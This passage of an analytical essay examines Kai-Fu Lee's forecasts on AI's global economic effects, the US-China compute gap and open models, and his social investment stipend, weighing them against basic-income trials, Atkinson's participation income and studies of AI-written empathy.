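| Northern Europe | $1.8 trillion | 9.9% |
| Developed Asia | $0.9 trillion | 10.4% |
| Southern Europe | $0.7 trillion | 11.5% |
| Latin America | $0.5 trillion | 5.4% |
| Africa, Oceania and the rest of Asia | $1.2 trillion | 5.6% |

China and North America together get $10.7 trillion, or 68 percent, which PwC rounds to 70. The share Lee gives for China and the United States is therefore nearly right, although PwC's figure covers all of North America.

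Lee is less accurate about what PwC's figure measures. PwC estimated how much larger AI would make the world's annual output in 2030, not a stock of wealth or AI companies' profits. It attributes 58 percent of the gain to consumers buying more because products are better or save them time. Much of China's gain would come from its large manufacturing sector becoming more productive. PwC calls the total a potential "prize" and warns against reading it as a growth forecast.

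In PwC's model, every region gains from AI, but poor countries gain less because they adopt it more slowly. That would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Lee describes a different mechanism, in which profits flow to the owners of AI and other countries are left with the unemployed.

### The two powers in 2026

Lee's view of the United States and China as the two AI superpowers fits the evidence on research better than the evidence on business. UNCTAD finds that they hold about two thirds of patents in advanced technologies such as AI and robotics, and that China is the only developing country with companies among the 100 that spend the most on research. But eight of the world's ten most valuable listed companies at the end of 2024 were American, and none was from mainland China.

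The difference in computing power is larger still. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarised Lee's new book as predicting that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. American export controls are a major reason for the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei will make will have about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

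Chinese laboratories have nevertheless made dependence easier to avoid by publishing the weights of many models, the values a model learns in training. Anyone can download these and run the model without sending data back to its developer. A bank in Nairobi could adapt one to its own customers, and the developer could not raise the price or switch it off. This interrupts the feedback loop and removes much of what Lee expected the "parent" country to gain. Hugging Face, in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, describes growing use of free models that need relatively little computing power. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) considers cooperation on open models essential to making AI a "shared public good", according to the Daily Tribune's *UNDP: AI may widen inequality* (2026).

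The bank still needs computers, and China can't yet offer an alternative to American chips on a large scale. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home. The laboratories could also stop publishing their best models.

### Access to AI and the ability to use it

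Recent research on poor countries focuses less than Lee did on who owns AI. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, compared with about 5 percent in many of the poorest. The report warns that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. Its main concerns are skills, computing power and government, and UNDP economist Philip Schellekens calls capability the "central fault line" in UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025).

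Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, give reasons to think that free models won't be enough. They studied how countries moved up and down the world rankings over five-year periods. At the pace they found, a country in the lowest group for capital, such as machinery, takes 16 years on average to leave it. The average is 32 years for education and skills, and 44 for productivity, meaning how much a country produces with what it has. Leaving the lowest productivity group takes 79 years for countries with below-median education and skills, and 28 for the others. Better-educated countries also tend to have better managers, banks and public services, so Imam and Temple don't claim that schooling causes the difference. As a historical comparison, they cite tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle for lack of fuel, credit and repair shops.

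IMF economists expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and that better preparation would probably not close the whole gap. Che and colleagues find that Asia's poorer economies adopt AI later and at first face a higher cost of capital. They describe the divergence as temporary, though possibly long-lasting, whereas the dependent countries in Lee's account have no obvious way to recover.

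Lee has narrowed his warning. In 2017 he wrote that "most countries" would be unable to tax the highly profitable AI companies. In December 2026, Ganglani reports, he said that taxing the wealth AI creates and giving it to displaced workers "can work for most countries", but that poor ones "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax". A middle-income country without an AI giant could still tax the banks, factories and shops that profit from using AI, but the poorest countries have few of those.

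## Paying people for care, service and learning

Lee's remedy is a government salary that he calls the social investment stipend. In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, he proposes paying it to people who devote their time to care work, community service or education. Care work includes raising or home-schooling young children, looking after ageing parents and helping a friend with a disability. Community service means roughly what volunteers do now, such as running after-school programmes, guiding visitors round parks or recording old people's memories. Education ranges from training for technical jobs to classes that might turn a hobby into a career. In a Chinese version of the essay, Lee adds environmental restoration, which he had seen volunteers doing in Taiwan.

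The only condition is that recipients do one of these things. Lee wants the salary to be "respectable", so that the work carries some pride, and he would pay for it out of the wealth AI creates. He doesn't say how much it would be, how many hours it would require or who would check them. He offers the stipend to anyone who does the work, but also describes the choices as being for workers whom AI has displaced, so it isn't clear whether a mother who has never had a paid job could apply. Lee admits that many difficult questions remain, and adds in the Chinese version that some answers may have to wait until AI is widely used.

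### How the proposal changed

In his June 2017 essay for the New York Times, Lee called the idea a "conditional universal basic income". It was welfare for people in financial need, who would have to train for a job or commit to volunteering for a certain number of hours. His examples of volunteering were taking an old person to the doctor, mentoring in an orphanage and sponsoring someone at Alcoholics Anonymous. Taxes on wealthy companies would pay for the scheme.

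The 2018 stipend has no means test and covers care for one's own family. Lee also stopped calling it welfare. Having no means test is an improvement if the aim is to restore people's dignity, since such a test requires them to prove that they can't support themselves. But he was not committed to one design. In a talk about the book, he preferred subsidies for modestly paid professions that need more workers, such as teaching, according to Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*.

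By 2020 Lee was writing mainly about retraining. He proposed "relearn, recalibrate and renaissance". People would train for safer work, employers would redesign jobs around AI, and everyone would have more time for creative interests. He wanted governments to subsidise vocational courses, and praised an Amazon programme that paid hourly staff up to $12,000 a year towards qualifications in fields such as nursing. He also called for better pay in care, but did not mention the stipend.

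In December 2026, Lee proposed taxing AI wealth and passing the money to displaced workers. As Ganglani reports it, the proposal doesn't require them to care for anyone or study. Lee may have left that requirement out of a short interview, but without it the proposal is close to the cash payments he used to criticise.

### His case against basic income

Lee calls UBI an "economic painkiller" and objects that cash replaces a wage but not the purpose that came with the job. He thinks UBI appeals to technology entrepreneurs because it is simple and lets them go back to work without worrying about the people their products displace. He doesn't reject income support altogether, and his undated essay on basic income starts with a guarantee of food, shelter and basic health care.

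Research on employment partly supports him. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that paid work gives people status, a structure for their time and a sense of purpose, and that basic income may not replace these. Volunteering can provide similar benefits, which supports Lee's proposal. But the review also finds that when unemployed people withdraw from social life, the main causes are lack of money and loss of standing. Cash would help with the first cause, so it does more than Lee acknowledges.

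Lee also argues in the undated essay that a successful entrepreneur might use a basic income to build a company, while most displaced workers would not know which occupation to train for. This warning about retraining is reasonable, but it applies equally to a stipend that pays people to train. Officials could choose the courses, but they would also have to predict which jobs will be safe, and Lee has had to revise his own list of safe jobs since 2018.

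*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on research into economies that no longer depend on growth, but reaches a conclusion similar to Lee's. It warns that UBI could leave a "meaning vacuum" and proposes using the gains from AI to guarantee people socially valuable jobs.

### What cash trials have found

Critics of basic income often predict that recipients will stop working. Lee doesn't make that claim, and worries more about depression.

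The most thorough American trial enrolled 3,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group. They used most of the extra time for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even a small increase in time spent on childcare. The larger payment had no significant effect on degrees earned. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

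These results support Lee's argument more than they weaken it. Most recipients kept working, but the money did not lead them to take up care or study, and it made them happier only briefly. The trial can't test his prediction of depression, because the participants had not lost their occupations to machines. In July 2025 OpenResearch, the laboratory behind the trial, added that parents who received the larger payment spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. If so, the cash improved care without adding hours to it, and a stipend paid by the hour would not reward this kind of improvement.

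Smaller trials have found mixed effects on employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots since 2017, of which 30 were randomised and reported employment. On average, these 30 raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but the four largest, which included more than half of all recipients, lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 gave money to 151 people or fewer, and the trials lost an average of 37 percent of their participants before the end. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that supports cash payments, interprets more than 40 pilots as showing that the payments strengthen employment in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026). Its evidence includes studies without random assignment and recipients' own accounts.

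Some pilots counted unpaid care at home as employment. Corinth and Mayhew call this unconventional, but Lee would like society to count care that way. All these pilots paid cash without conditions, so they can't show whether requiring care, service or study in return, as Lee proposes, would work better. To test this, researchers would have to give one group of displaced workers unconditional cash and another the same sum with Lee's requirement.

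### Participation income and the problem of checking

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed something similar in *The Case for a Participation Income* in 1996. He wanted to pay a basic income to everyone who made a social contribution, whether by working as an employee or for themselves, looking for work, studying, caring for dependants or doing approved voluntary work. People who were retired, ill or disabled would also qualify. Atkinson thought voters would accept a basic income more readily if recipients had to give something in return.

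Lee's stipend has much the same condition as Atkinson's payment, but it is meant as a salary for people whose main occupation would be care, service or study. Atkinson's payment would top up the incomes of nearly all adults, including those with ordinary jobs.

In 2007 Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton objected that officials could not run Atkinson's scheme both cheaply and fairly. Suppose a man says he spends thirty hours a week looking after his mother. An official can check by asking for a diary and visiting the house, but this costs money, intrudes on the family and penalises people who are bad at paperwork. If the official accepts his signature as proof, anyone who signs can be paid, and the scheme becomes in effect a basic income. The government could instead pay only for work that an organisation certifies, but then the man gets nothing for looking after his mother.

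They were writing eleven years before Lee proposed his stipend, but their objection is more serious for it than for Atkinson's scheme. Under Atkinson's scheme, most people would qualify through payroll, pension or medical records that the state already holds. Lee's recipients would mostly be carers, volunteers and students, and only the students' colleges would keep comparable records. A salary also gives people more reason to cheat than a small top-up does. Lee says in the Chinese version that he doesn't want to force people into a narrow range of activities through command and control, which suggests he would prefer light checks. A job guarantee would be easier to check, because a supervisor would see who turned up, but it would leave out much of the family care that Lee wants to reward.

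### Whether only people can give care

The stipend would make little sense if machines could do the caring too. In the *Blueprint* essay, Lee says they can't, because AI has no feelings and so cannot love. He imagines a "doctor of love" who visits patients at home and tells them about others who survived, while an AI system works out the treatment. But a machine that feels nothing might still make a patient feel cared for, and the human carer could lose their job as a result.

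After Lee's 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Robert Klitzman of Columbia University pointed out that developers were already building counselling apps. Lee replied that comfort is hard to measure, which makes it hard to train a system to provide it, that chatbots can fail catastrophically, and that many people would refuse an AI counsellor even if it did an adequate job. He concluded that for at least a couple of decades human jobs would be "a good stop-gap solution, if not permanent solution".

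His point about measurement no longer holds. Developers now train language models on people's ratings of their replies, so a system can learn to maximise comfort. The results are good, at least in writing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found in four experiments with 556 participants that readers rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that in most of eight studies AI's answers seemed at least as empathetic as doctors'. In one of those studies, 64 patients who didn't know who had written each answer gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians 2.70.

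Lee has better evidence for his claim that people want care from other people. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, though less so if they suspected the person had used AI. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with 272 people and a newer model, and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

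People who can choose also lean towards humans, but only slightly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose a human reply 57 to 62 percent of the time, but rated the AI replies they chose more highly than the human ones. When student assistants wrote the human replies, AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The lead fell to about 0.2 when crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy wrote them. Skilled carers can therefore come close to AI on this measure, but an untrained worker who has just lost an office job may not.

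Lee expected people to refuse AI counsellors, but it seems that some will get used to them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one for a five-minute text chat. Only those who had asked for AI rated it above a human listener. But talking to AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had wanted at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences away from humans if the conversations became personal.

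All these experiments used written messages, and the human writers were mostly strangers. The results show little about care from a nurse who has known a patient for years, or about washing and lifting someone who can't stand. Physical care is also protected from automation for a different reason, which is that robots still lack the dexterity to do it. According to 澎湃新闻, Lee said in August 2026 that open-ended manual work would be harder to automate for the next five to ten years. If robots improve after that, this protection will weaken.

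At the same event Lee based his case on trust. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) quotes him as saying that people will entrust their future, their safety or their children only to a person. His examples were nurses, teachers, tour guides, and people who sell insurance and property. This claim is easier to defend than the one about love, because it could hold even if AI became the better carer. It is already false as a universal rule, since passengers in driverless taxis entrust their safety to a machine, though parents may well be slower to entrust a baby to one.

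### Whether care can absorb displaced workers

Lee writes in the *Blueprint* essay that jobs involving love and empathy could replace "many, if not all" of the jobs lost to automation, which he puts at half. In 2020 he supported his hopes for care by citing a World Health Organization forecast that the world would be short of about 18 million health workers by 2030. But 45 percent of American jobs, the middle of his range, is about 72 million, four times that worldwide shortage. The organisation has since reduced its forecast to about 11 million, and most of the shortage is in poorer countries that can't afford to hire the workers they need.

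The stipend partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on job vacancies. A daughter can look after her father whether or not a care home is hiring. The limits are how much the government will pay and how much care people want from one another.

The stipend could also change what paid carers earn. Lee expected displaced workers to crowd into care and hold down wages. A stipend of $30,000 a year would counter this. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of about $35,000, so many would hesitate to look after strangers for only a few thousand dollars more than they could get for looking after their own parents. Agencies would have to raise pay to keep them. But if stipend recipients worked free for charities and care homes, they would undercut the paid staff there. Lee's rules would need to specify which kinds of service compete with existing jobs.

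The economists Nancy Folbre and Julie Nelson argued in *For Love or Money—Or Both?* (2000) that people can be paid for care and still care sincerely, answering the worry that payment turns affection into a transaction. They also argued that the effect of payment depends on how the carer understands it. It can strengthen the wish to help if it feels like recognition, or weaken it if it feels like control. Lee clearly intends his stipend as recognition, but inspectors who visit homes and count hours would make it feel more like control, so strict checking could damage the care it is meant to protect.

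### What it might cost

Lee gives no figure for the stipend, so the amounts here are illustrative. If the United States paid $30,000 a year to one in five of its roughly 160 million workers, a share near the bottom of Lee's range for net unemployment, 32 million people would receive a total of $960 billion a year. That is 3 percent of a GDP of about $32 trillion, before counting administration, any savings on other benefits and any tax that recipients pay on the stipend. Giving $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million residents, the kind of UBI Lee dismisses in his undated essay, would cost nearly 11 percent of GDP.

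The cost depends heavily on who would be eligible, which Lee left open. Tens of millions of Americans already look after children or relatives without pay, and every ten million who qualified would add $300 billion to the cost, or about 0.9 percent of GDP.

Even the 3 percent version would cost roughly twice what the federal corporate income tax has raised in recent years. Lee accepted in 2017 that taxes would have to be high, but he expected AI companies to make enormous profits that the government could tax. If competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers instead, as Robert Atkinson predicts, the government would have to collect much of the money from those customers.
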